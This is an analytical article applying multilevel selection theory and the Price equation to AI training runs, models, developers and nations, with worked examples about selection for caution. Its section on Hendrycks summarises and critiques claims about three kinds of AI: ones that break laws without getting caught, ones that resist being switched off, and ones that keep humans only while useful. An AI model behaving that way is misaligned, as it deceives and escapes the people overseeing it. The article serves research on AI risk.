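# Multilevel selection of AI systems: training runs, developers, markets and nations

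## The nested levels at which AI systems are selected

Multilevel selection is the idea that selection can act at several levels of a nested hierarchy at the same time. Biologists developed it for genes within organisms and organisms within groups. AI systems sit in a roughly similar hierarchy. A developer, meaning an organisation that trains and releases AI models, starts many training runs and keeps few of them. It releases some of the resulting models and shelves others. Developers compete with each other for customers and capital, and their countries compete with other countries. The traits of future AI systems will depend partly on what engineers deliberately build into them and partly on which runs, models, developers and countries survive selection at each level.

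In a hypothetical example, a developer starts six training runs that differ in the mix of training text and in the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data and the starting weights (the numerical values that training adjusts). Two runs become unstable, and engineers stop them. The engineers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, from the other four runs and continue from the best one. Further training turns that checkpoint into three candidates: one strong at programming, one pleasant to talk to and one cheap to run. A release team tests all three, releases the one that is strong at programming and shelves the others. Customers then choose between the new model and its rivals. Their fees pay for the developer's next, larger round of training, while a competitor whose model found few buyers cuts back or sells itself.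 Selection among countries happens through many separate decisions. Investors decide which country's data centres to finance, engineers decide where to work, and foreign governments decide whose models and chips to buy. The developer's success improves its country's standing in all of these decisions.

| Level | Units that vary | Who chooses | What fitness means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run or checkpoint | Runs with different seeds or data, and saved copies from each | Engineers | Whether the weights go on to further training |
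| Model | Candidates inside a developer, then released models | Release teams, later users | Deployment, users, successors built from the model |
| Developer | Organisations that train and release models | Customers, investors, regulators | Revenue, capital, computing power |
| National ecosystem | The developers, chips, capital, talent, users and rules of one country or bloc | Many firms, workers and governments at once | Share of the world's AI capacity and use |

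Selection is the change in a population that comes from keeping or copying some variants more than others. Fitness is how much a unit contributes to the next round, and the table's last column defines it for each kind of unit. A level of selection is a rank in the hierarchy at which units differ in fitness. For example, if every developer grew at the same rate whatever it released, developers would still be a rank in the hierarchy, but there would be no selection among them.

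House mice are a biological example of selection acting on the same genes at three levels. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes gene variants that get into more than half of the working sperm of a male with one copy, so selection within the animal favors them. Selection among animals works against them, because mice with two copies die or are sterile. Where the variants cause sterility, selection among populations also works against them, because a small population goes extinct if every mouse in it has two copies. How common the variants are in the wild depends on all three levels.

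The levels are nested more loosely in AI than in biology. A mouse is made of its cells, but a released model is not made of the training runs its developer discarded. Instead, runs belong to a project, models to a developer's range, and developers to a country. Which country a developer belongs to can be unclear when it trains models in one and raises money in another.

### Lewontin's three conditions

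Evolution requires more than choosing among variants. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles that together produce it: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. People usually shorten these to variation, differing success and inheritance.

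Lewontin's principles require neither a specific mechanism of inheritance nor scarcity. He said that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also pointed out that the logic still holds if "population" or "species" replaces "individual", so the principles can also apply to AI models and companies.

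AI models easily meet the variation condition, since they differ in their skills, manner and what they refuse to do. They also differ in success. One model gains millions of users and its developer builds on it, while another is withdrawn from sale within months. Models inherit traits through their developers, who can continue training from an older model's weights or train a new model on an older one's outputs (distillation). Hendrycks (2023) observed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

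*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that deliberately set up all three conditions. Language-model agents played a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the group but selfishness benefits the individual player, and later generations could inherit the strategies of successful earlier agents. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%. The models are now old, and the agents inherited strategies rather than weights, but the experiment shows that the same selection process can lead to quite different outcomes depending on the models it starts with.

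Inheritance is also what differs most between the levels. Suppose that one of the six runs in the imagined example did well because of a lucky seed. If the next model starts from fresh random weights, it does not inherit that luck, and choosing the run was a single round of filtering. If the run did well because of its data mix, the developer can reuse the mix, and improvements can accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) compares two cases that philosophers of biology use to illustrate this contrast. Dark peppered moths became more common when their surroundings changed, but they already existed. Darwin's finches, after many rounds of selection on new variation, ended up with beaks that no ancestor had. Picking the best of six runs is like the moth case because it selects among variants that already exist. Producing something new in the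 way the finches did requires inheritance over several rounds.

### Why a level is not a size

The order of levels in the table does not depend on size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) notes that writers usually define levels by part and whole, with things at one level making up the things at the next. In *Levels of Organization*, Eronen proposes replacing talk of levels with the better-defined notions of scale and composition, which he treats as separate. AI gives good reason to keep scale and composition separate. Copies of one popular model may run in data centres on four continents and draw more power than everything in its developer's offices, yet the model ranks below the developer because it is one of several products that the developer can promote or withdraw. A laboratory of fifty people and a company of a hundred thousand are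 at the same level when they compete for the same customers.

Something is a unit of selection if it succeeds or fails as a whole. The philosopher David Hull called such a thing an "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some things get copied more than others. He distinguished it from the replicator, which passes on its structure. When a deer outruns a predator, the deer is the interactor and its genes are the replicators. For AI, the interactor might be a deployed model, and the replicators its weights or its training recipe.

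The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on units of selection identifies two more questions under the same heading: which entity benefits in the long run, and which one acquires adaptations. Identifying the interactor answers neither. For example, a country's AI sector may win or lose share as a whole, and so count as a unit of selection, even if no feature of that country evolved for the purpose of winning.

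### Learning and selection

Training also improves models, but it works differently from the levels of selection. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a program runs the model on some data and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. It repeats this with fresh data an enormous number of times. The basic procedure keeps only one current set of weights, with no alternatives to choose from. By contrast, when engineers compare six finished runs and keep one, they are choosing from a population, and their choice doesn't change the weights of the model they keep.

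Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction between development and selection. They liken gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the decisions of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. In the definition that follows, however, they call gradient descent the "most salient selection pressure" in the making of today's strongest systems, and they list replacement by developers and users among the pressures that could become more relevant in future. This inconsistency arises because they define a selection pressure broadly, as any force that shapes a system's evolution by influencing how it adapts to its environment. Gradient descent fits that definition but not one that requires a population.

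Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, is stricter about what counts as evolution. He asks which distinctions about the world a language model must preserve to predict text well, and he classes everything that happens within a training run as "developmental optimisation". In his account, evolution happens among whole trained models and their lineages (a lineage is a model with its ancestors and descendants). The population mathematics assumes, among other things, a stable environment and parents chosen in proportion to their success. He thinks these assumptions are more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny models than for the commercial market.

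In his account, learning and selection can favor different traits. Pre-training, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, rewards predicting the next word or word-fragment. Benchmarks, deployment and user preferences decide which models developers keep and build on. A model's ability to write valid proofs or working programs may have little effect on how well it predicts the next word but a large effect on whether anyone keeps it. Spelling habits can matter more for prediction than for selection. So a trait that training barely affects may still be under strong selection. Later training blurs this distinction somewhat, since developers can train directly on what the evaluations measure.

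Learning can shape a model far more than selection among training runs can. Choosing one run out of eight supplies at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of weights in response to a vast body of text. Selection can still determine which of several already complicated models is kept, and this matters most for traits that differ between runs and that the training loss does not measure.

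Some cases are hard to place on either side of the boundary. Lewontin remarked that development involves selection, since cell types in a growing body divide at different rates. Similarly, in AI training methods modelled on evolution, engineers train a population of models in parallel and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones. It is sensible to judge each step by whether several variants existed and whether some left more copies or successors than others. A single procedure may include some steps that meet these conditions and others that don't.

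### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Reasoning about selection among groups is much older than AI. Darwin wrote in 1871 that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. A century later, Lewontin found plenty of theory about selection above and below the individual but almost no direct evidence for it. By then or soon after, scholars had applied Darwinian reasoning to ideas and economies.

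In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known application of natural selection to AI. He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition among corporations and among militaries erodes safety measures until success alone determines which designs survive. He also argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the special circumstances that sometimes produce altruism do not hold between AIs and humans. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He offered this as an alternative to accounts of AI risk that focus on a single system going wrong in a single laboratory.

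He illustrates the mechanism with two companies. One tells its AI never to break the law, and the other tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has every option the first has and more, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it. An AI that has become awkward to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if nobody planned this. He thinks selection among groups does not solve this problem. A group of AIs would keep humans only as long as humans added something to it, and groups whose members cooperate with each other may be vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

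The premise about dominance is the weaker of the two. Hendrycks shows convincingly enough that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions would also hold in a market where customers paid extra for honest and obedient systems. They imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. He relies mostly on history to argue which traits will spread. Developers moved from rule-based programs that people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks performed better. He grants that there are commercial reasons to make models safer but judges that the demand for performance outweighs them. That judgment is a reading of one trend, which involves opacity more than selfishness. Critics also dispute whether developers are more like breeders than like a wild environment.

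Hendrycks writes that, since selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense it is. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt fast, if there are many different ones, and if economic or international competition is fierce, and he calls this plausible. He does not measure the intensity or estimate it separately for training runs, models, developers and countries, although his conclusion is sensitive to the intensity at each level. A release team that reliably rejects deceptive candidates and a market that rewards deception would both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and the kind of model that spreads would depend on how strongly each one selects.

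## The Price equation and how it divides change between levels

The Price equation expresses exactly how strongly selection acts at each level. It splits the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into one term for selection at each level, plus a term for differences between parents and descendants.

George Price published the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a two-page note that was mainly about genes but included an example from education. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, those who pass will have a higher average IQ than those who started, even if nobody's IQ changed. If the course also changes people's IQs, the average moves for a second reason, and the equation separates the two effects.

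### Deriving the equation

Each member i of the starting population has a population share qᵢ, a trait value zᵢ and a fitness wᵢ, which is the number of descendants it leaves. The share of the next generation that descends from i is q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄, where w̄ is average fitness. The average trait value among i's descendants is z′ᵢ, and Δzᵢ = z′ᵢ − zᵢ.

These definitions group descendants by their ancestor, whatever their own traits. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives the example of a person from a group whose members are 160 cm tall and whose child grows to 170 cm. The child counts as a descendant of the 160 cm group, even though another group's members are 170 cm tall. Likewise, a reckless successor to a cautious AI model counts as a descendant of the cautious model.

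The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, adds and subtracts Σ q′ᵢzᵢ, which leaves the total unchanged and allows the terms to regroup:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ

In the first sum the traits stay fixed and the shares change. In the second the shares stay at their new values and the traits change. Substituting qᵢwᵢ/w̄ for q′ᵢ and multiplying everything by w̄ gives the usual form:

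w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average across members of each member's difference from average fitness multiplied by its difference from the average trait value. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. E(w Δz), the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by each ancestor's number of descendants.

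Price could usually ignore the transmission term for genes. He noted that if reproduction passes on a gene at random, the term is zero apart from sampling accidents, which tend to average out. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI models, because developers design each successor to be different.

### Models within developers within nations

Price published the extension to groups in 1972, and in 1975 the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed it into a way of analysing group selection. The derivation also holds when i is a group, so let i be a developer. Then zᵢ is the average trait of the developer's models, and Δzᵢ is the change in that average. A developer's models are themselves a population, so the Price equation also applies to Δzᵢ and splits it into selection among those models and differences between the models and their successors. Frank points out that this substitution can be repeated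 for as many levels as can be distinguished in the data.

For models within developers within nations, the result is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov_N(W, Z) + E[Cov_D(W, Z)] + E[Cov_M(w, z)] + E(w Δz)

Lowercase letters refer to single models, and capital letters refer to averages over a developer's or a nation's models. The subscripts N, D and M show whether a covariance is taken across nations, across developers within a nation, or across one developer's models. Each nation and developer counts in proportion to its number of models.

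| Term | What it measures, if the trait is caution |
|---|---|
| Cov_N(W, Z) | Whether nations with more cautious models contribute more models to the next generation |
| E[Cov_D(W, Z)] | Whether, within a nation, developers with more cautious models contribute more |
| E[Cov_M(w, z)] | Whether, within a developer, cautious models leave more successors than the others |
| E(w Δz) | Whether successors are more or less cautious than the models they descend from |

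### A worked example with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have ten models each. Eight of A's models and two of B's are cautious. Customers trust a developer more if more of its models are cautious, which helps everything the developer sells. Within each developer, however, product teams prefer models that hesitate less. A model's fitness is 1, plus the share of its developer's models that are cautious, minus 0.3 if the model is cautious. Successors inherit caution unchanged, so the transmission term is zero.

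| | Developer A | Developer B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious share before | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Average fitness of cautious models | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Average fitness of other models | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| Average fitness of all models | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| Expected number of successors | 15.6 | 11.4 | 27 |
| Cautious share after | 0.769 | 0.158 | 0.511 |

A's average fitness and cautious share are above the overall averages by 0.21 and 0.3, and B's are below by the same amounts. The between-developer term is therefore 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063. Within each developer, caution lowers fitness by 0.3 and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-developer term is −0.3 × 0.16 = −0.048. The sum is 0.015. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.35 gives a rise of 0.011 in the overall cautious share, from 0.500 to 0.511.

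So the cautious share rises overall even though it falls within both developers, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Cautious models do worse than the other models at the same developer, but most cautious models are at A, and A grows faster. The between-developer term outweighs the within-developer term because the developers' cautious shares differ widely and customers strongly favour the developer with the higher share.

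The total can be divided in several ways, and 0.063 and −0.048 are the result of one of them. Another method, contextual analysis, regresses fitness on the model's own caution and the share of cautious models at its developer. In this example it gives +0.090 for the developer's cautious share and −0.075 for the model's own caution, which again add up to 0.015. The two methods give different figures because A's many cautious models each lose 0.3 in fitness, and the Price equation subtracts part of that loss from A's advantage.

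The choice between the Price equation and contextual analysis matters most when the developer has no influence. If customers ignored a developer's reputation and only the 0.3 penalty on individual models remained, the Price equation's between-developer term would be −0.027, since A has more of the penalised models and would grow more slowly. Contextual analysis would put the developer's effect at zero. For AI, this means a non-zero between-developer term can arise even if customers look only at individual models. The philosopher Samir Okasha treats contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation, while Frank considers it a natural extension, since the equation does not assume that the trait is the only cause of fitness.

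### Redesign between generations

Engineers deliberately change models between generations. For example, they retrain a model to refuse fewer harmless requests or to check more often before deleting files. These changes make the successor differ from its parent, so they belong in the transmission term. Frank stresses that this term covers every influence outside the selection term, including accidents.

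Redesign can easily outweigh selection. In the worked example, suppose engineers make one in ten successors of cautious models less cautious because users complained about refusals. The transmission term becomes −0.069, more than four times the size of the selection total (0.015). The cautious share falls from 0.50 to 0.46, even though selection still favours caution.

New developers can produce the same fall. The original equation assumes that every descendant has an ancestor in the starting population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended it to newcomers without one, and Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the new generation, the total change is 1 − p times the ordinary change, plus p times the newcomers' average minus the old average. Suppose nobody redesigns a model, but a tenth of the new generation comes from a start-up whose models all lack caution. The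 cautious share again ends at 0.46. In both cases, someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the market selects against caution.

Telling the explanations apart requires records of descent. Descent is harder to record for AI models than for most animals, because a developer may build a model from one model's weights and another model's outputs. Frank's version of the equation allows for mixed descent by assigning a fraction of such a descendant to each ancestor. For AI models, someone has to choose those fractions, and there is no obvious rule for weighing inherited weights against training on another model's outputs.

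The transmission term can also hide selection at a lower level. If released models are the units, an improvement from one release to the next counts as transmission. But part of that improvement may have come from choosing the best of several training runs. With data on the discarded runs, one could expand the equation again and give that part its own selection term. A large transmission term therefore shows only that the change happened below the level of the units counted.

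Gradient descent is a less obvious case. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with a population of alternative parameter settings and shrinks the differences between them until a single setting remains. In that limit, the equation's selection term becomes a step along the gradient, as in ordinary training. The second term covers direct changes to the parameters, such as momentum, which carries over part of the algorithm's earlier steps. Gradient descent can therefore look mathematically like selection among alternatives that never existed as separate models. When the population consists of models that developers actually built, however, the same training counts as transmission, which fits Dalla Riva's view of training as development.

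A second way of writing the equation, also in Frank's 2012 paper, separates redesign from success more cleanly:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

The last term now gives the average effect of redesign when every parent counts equally, however many successors it has. The covariance includes only what successors inherit. With the one-in-ten redesign, engineers contribute −0.05 and selection +0.01, for the same total of −0.04. This version is useful for questions about a developer's policy, while the standard version gives the effect of redesign on the models that followed.

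### Harré's equation for people and AI agents

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the multilevel equation to organisations in which people work with AI agents. The groups are teams, departments or firms, the trait is performance (π), and fitness is the ability to persist, grow and gain influence. For an AI agent, fitness could mean how often people use it or how much computing power it gets. Harré separates performance from fitness because a team can do excellent work and still fail to expand, for example if the organisation's rules stop its methods from spreading.

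Harré's basic equation has a between-group and a within-group covariance but no transmission term. It is complete only if performance does not change between rounds or the changes cancel out. The omission is serious for AI because Harré says developers can update AI systems orders of magnitude faster than human abilities evolve. Updates change performance directly, so they belong in the missing term.

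He then divides the within-group part between humans (h) and AI agents (a) and adds two cross terms:

w̄ Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + E[Cov(w_h, π_h)] + E[Cov(w_a, π_a)] + E[Cov(w_h, π_a)] + E[Cov(w_a, π_h)]

Here W and Π are a group's average fitness and performance. Each cross term is a covariance between one party's fitness and the other's performance. For example, Cov(w_h, π_a) is positive if the people who advance fastest also have the best AI tools. Harré's technical appendix defines these terms and interprets their signs, but does not derive the terms from the equation for individuals. It also weights each human-AI pair by how much the two work together.

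Harré's four within-group terms do follow if the unit of selection is a human-AI pair. If the pair's fitness is w_h + w_a and its performance is π_h + π_a, the covariance of these two sums expands into exactly those four terms. An organisation that keeps, expands or dissolves such pairs as wholes would fit his equation.

If people and agents succeed separately, the cross terms have no place. An ordinary partition of individuals contains the covariance among humans and the covariance among AI agents, each weighted by that type's share of the group. It also contains one term that compares the two types:

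(human share) × (AI share) × (w̄_h − w̄_a) × (π̄_h − π̄_a)

This last term is positive if the type that performs better on average also has the higher average fitness.

In a small example, Harré's equation gives a rise in average performance that does not happen. Ann and Bob both perform at 1, but Ann has a fitness of 2 and Bob a fitness of 0. Ann's AI agent performs at 2 and Bob's at 0, and both agents have a fitness of 1. The four start with an average performance of 1. In the next round Ann counts twice, Bob disappears and each agent counts once, so the average is still 1. The covariances among humans and among agents are zero, but the cross term between human fitness and AI performance is 1, so the equation gives a rise from 1 to 2. If each human-AI pair instead grew or shrank as a unit, the average combined performance of a pair would rise from 2 to 2.5, because Ann's good agent would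 multiply along with her.

The cross terms are still worth measuring because they show who works with which tools, but they cannot show why. Ann may have succeeded because of her agent, or received the better agent because she had already succeeded. Harré describes his basic equation as free of causal assumptions, yet his appendix treats the cross terms as measures of causal relationships. He says that how to estimate the cross terms from real organisational data is an open question.

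### The objection that the equation is only an identity

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no observation could contradict it. The economist Matthijs van Veelen considers this a serious weakness. He and his colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but unhelpful.

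Van Veelen's technical objection, in *The problem with the price equation* (2020), is that the equation's terms are in general meaningless, although he accepts that they have a meaningful interpretation for some simple linear models. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* explains the statistical problem. Statisticians use regression coefficients to estimate a model's parameters, and the estimates make sense only if the model has the right form. The Price equation yields coefficients for any data, as if every relationship were a straight line.

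The two-developer example has this problem. Under its fitness rule, a developer's bonus rises steadily with its share of cautious models. Suppose that customers instead give a bonus of 0.8 to any developer with mostly cautious models and 0.2 to any other. The fitness values in the table and the terms 0.063 and −0.048 all stay the same. But if A replaced one cautious model with a less cautious one, its bonus would drop to 0.7 under the original rule and stay at 0.8 under the new one. A regulator would want to know which rule holds, but couldn't learn this from the Price equation.

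The Price equation alone cannot predict the following rounds either, because a forecast requires an assumption about whether the original rule continues to hold. If it does, and successors still inherit caution unchanged, the cautious share rises to about 0.530 after three rounds, then falls to about 0.492 after six, lower than at the start. By the third round A has nearly three quarters of all models, so less difference remains between the developers, and the decline inside A counts for more.

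Frank accepts most of this criticism. He had called the equation a mathematical tautology years before van Veelen's criticism, and he agrees that it solves no problem that other methods cannot. He replies that any method needs further assumptions to predict more than one step, and that the Price equation predicts as well as the others given the same assumptions. He values the equation because it reveals connections, as other mathematical identities do. *Price's equation made clear* gives group selection as an example. Biologists used to add group selection to their models as an extra force, but in the Price equation it appears as a component of ordinary natural selection.

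Price wrote that recognising the covariance does not help with numerical calculation but helps greatly with evolutionary reasoning. He also acknowledged that a straight line may fit individual cases badly and still give the correct change for the whole population. Van Veelen's criticism is strongest against people who treat the slope of that line as a stable cause, and weaker against those who use the equation as an accounting method for one round of change.

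*The Generalized Price Equation* addresses van Veelen's objection by deriving a family of similar identities, one for each model that might have generated the data. Researchers would use the usual statistical tests to choose among them before interpreting the terms. That requires enough units to tell the models apart. Two developers are too few to distinguish a reward that rises steadily with caution from one that begins at a threshold, and there are not many more national ecosystems than that.

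Having few units causes problems even when there is no choice of model to make. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* points out that chance alone can inflate the covariance. If A had grown faster only because of a lucky contract, the between-developer term would still be 0.063. Biologists call such chance differences in success drift, and drift matters most when there are few units.

As an accounting method, the Price equation specifies what data a claim about AI selection needs. Someone who says that the market favours deceptive models, for example, would have to measure deception in the same way in two successive generations and record which models descend from which and how much each contributed to the next generation. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. If all leading models deceive equally often, the variance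 is zero, and selection among them cannot change their average rate of deception, however much customers reward it.

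## What decides which level dominates

In the example with two developers, caution helps a developer as a whole but handicaps each model that has it. Whether a trait like this spreads depends on how much it helps the group, how much it handicaps each member that has it, and how much the groups differ in the trait.

### The threshold for a costly trait

Let g be 1 for a cautious model and 0 for any other, and let G be the share of cautious models at its developer. The model's fitness is

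w = 1 + bG − cg

where b is the benefit of belonging to a cautious developer and c is the cost of being cautious. In the example b is 1 and c is 0.3. If successors inherit caution unchanged, the Price equation leaves only the covariance of fitness and trait:

w̄ Δḡ = Cov(w, g) = b Cov(G, g) − c Var(g)

Cov(G, g) equals Var(G), because the differences between models at the same developer cancel out. Caution therefore spreads if b Var(G) is larger than c Var(g), or

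F > c/b, where F = Var(G)/Var(g)

F is the fraction of the trait's total variance that lies between groups. It ranges from 0, when every developer has the same share of cautious models, to 1, when each developer's models are either all cautious or all incautious.

Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, calls this fraction relatedness, because the condition is a version of Hamilton's rule. Hamilton showed that helping relatives can spread if relatedness times the benefit to them exceeds the cost to the helper, since relatives tend to carry the same genes. The rule can apply to AI models without a common ancestor, as long as models at one developer resemble each other more than they resemble models elsewhere.

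In the example, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between developers is 0.3² = 0.09, so F is 0.36. This is above the threshold c/b of 0.30, so caution spreads slightly. If the developers then copy each other's methods until their cautious shares are 0.6 and 0.4, half of all models are still cautious, but F falls to 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The overall cautious share then drops by about 0.048 in one round, even though customers and product teams behave as before.

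F also explains why caution eventually declined in the original example, even without copying. After three rounds, developer A's growth had reduced F to 0.29, just below the threshold.

Small groups reach the threshold more easily. Lehtonen points out that F is 1/n in groups of n unrelated members. With many developers of three models each, chance alone would put F at about 0.33, enough for caution to spread. This is because each model makes up a third of its developer's reputation, so a cautious model itself receives a third of the benefit, slightly more than the 0.3 it gives up.

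### Turnover, inheritance and copying

The threshold compares the levels over one round, but rounds can take longer at one level than at another. In the example, selection within developers contributed −0.048 per round and selection between them 0.063. If product teams replace models twice in the time it takes customers to switch developers once, the within-developer contribution roughly doubles to −0.096 and outweighs the 0.063 from selection between developers. Rounds are often shorter at lower levels, since a developer usually outlasts its models.

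How faithfully successors inherit differences can favour either level. Suppose successors keep all the differences between models at the same developer but only half the differences between developers, perhaps because a developer's safety practices lapse when staff leave. The between-developer contribution then falls to about 0.032, and caution declines. Caution spreads only if successors keep more than 76% of the differences between developers (0.048/0.063). Inheritance can also favour the developer level, because a written review process can outlast many models, while a lucky random seed may benefit only one.

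For small changes, these factors combine into a rough formula for each level:

change per year ≈ rounds per year × fidelity × covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

The covariance is large if units differ a lot in both trait and success, and the two are strongly correlated. Even intense competition at a level therefore does not select for or against caution if success there is unrelated to caution.

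Copying between groups shrinks the variance between them. If every developer moves a fraction m of the way towards the overall average, F is multiplied by (1 − m)². In the example, m = 0.09 is enough to bring F below 0.30, so even modest imitation can reverse the result. This assumes that developers copy each other indiscriminately. If they copy only the developer that grows fastest, imitation can spread that developer's traits and so strengthen selection between developers.

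### The number of units and the role of chance

Choosing from more candidates strengthens selection, but the gains diminish quickly. If candidates' trait values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 3 is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. These figures assume exact measurement of the trait, and noisy test scores reduce the gain.

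The amount of variation at each level also matters. If training runs have a standard deviation of 1 point on some measure of caution, picking the best of 100 gains about 2.5 points. If developers have a standard deviation of 5 points, picking the best of 3 gains about 4.2.

Candidates from one developer are rarely independent, because they share data and code. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of ρ, the best candidate's expected lead over the average shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 leads by only 0.79 standard deviations, less than the best of 3 independent candidates would.

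Having few units also makes it harder to tell selection from drift. In the example, caution gives developer A an advantage of 0.42 in average fitness over developer B (1.56 against 1.14). Suppose that luck, such as a lost contract or a long outage, also adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each developer's fitness. A would then grow more slowly than B in about 28% of rounds, and in those rounds the between-developer term would be negative even though customers reward caution. With fifty developers of each kind, the luck would nearly average out, and the cautious developers would almost always grow faster on average.

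Chance can also create the appearance of selection. If developers' growth is unrelated to their caution, a sample of five will still show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 39% of the time (again assuming normal distributions). Among a hundred training runs, a chance correlation that large is extremely unlikely. The problem is most serious for countries, because so few of them compete at the frontier.

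Drift still has consequences. If the less cautious of two developers fails because of a fire in its data centre, the survivor's practices shape later models just as they would if customers had preferred those practices. But the outcome is not evidence that the market rewards caution, and in a rerun the more cautious developer could easily be the one to fail.

### Two ways to count a group's success

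The calculations so far measure a developer's success by how many successors its models leave. One could instead count how many new developers it gives rise to. Biologists call these two kinds of multilevel selection MLS1, which counts members, and MLS2, which counts groups. Damuth and Heisler distinguished them in 1988, and Samir Okasha later built much of his work on levels of selection around the distinction.

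The two counts can point in opposite directions. Suppose developer C is cautious, developer D is not, and each has ten models. C grows to twenty models but remains one company. D still has ten models after a year, but some of its staff have left and taken four of the models to found a spin-off that works the same way.

| | Developer C | Developer D and its spin-off | Cautious share before | Cautious share after |
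|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 → 20 | 10 → 10 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Developers | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Caution becomes more common if one counts models but less common if one counts developers. The count of models is more relevant to how models behave in use, while the count of developers is more relevant to which safety practices new companies adopt.

*Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) argues that the two counts agree in the long run if groups have a maximum size. Once C reaches its limit, its kind of model can spread further only through new developers. Without a maximum size, one type of member could take over the population while the groups made of that type nearly died out, which Bourrat considers absurd. Okasha had argued that a group's success can be independent of its members' success, since an organism's fitness doesn't depend on its number of cells.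 Bourrat concedes that this argument would work if group size did not limit how much the members could reproduce.

Bourrat's condition may not hold for AI developers. A company can keep adding models, users and data centres without splitting up, and no obvious limit, like the one on an animal's body size, forces it to found new companies. A regulator that broke up large developers would impose such a limit. Without one, the two counts could differ for a long time, so anyone who claims that one kind of developer is winning has to specify which count they are using.

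### Where the Price equation and contextual analysis disagree

Lehtonen traces contextual analysis to the social sciences. Heisler and Damuth brought it into evolutionary biology in 1987, hoping to move the debate about group selection from theory to data. Because the regression includes both the individual's trait (g) and the group's average (G), each coefficient estimates the effect of one with the other held fixed. Multiplying the coefficients by the variances of g and G gives an individual and a group contribution to the change.

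The total always matches the Price equation's, but the two methods can disagree about whether group selection occurs at all. The two cases below use the earlier developers, with cautious shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The first is the earlier case in which customers ignore the developer's reputation. In the second, each developer has a fixed budget for ten successors, and its models compete for that budget. Cautious models still do worse than their siblings by 0.3, but both developers grow equally fast.

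| | Price: between developers | Price: within developers | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation has no effect: w = 1 − 0.3g | −0.027 | −0.048 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Fixed budget per developer: w = 1 − 0.3(g − G) | 0 | −0.048 | +0.027 | −0.075 |

The Price equation gives the wrong result in the first case, since the developer has no influence there. Contextual analysis gives the wrong result in the second case, which biologists call soft selection. It finds a group effect because a cautious model does better among cautious siblings, but the model does better only because those siblings are weaker competitors for the same budget. Okasha (2004), in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, found similar faults in three techniques and considered none wholly satisfactory.

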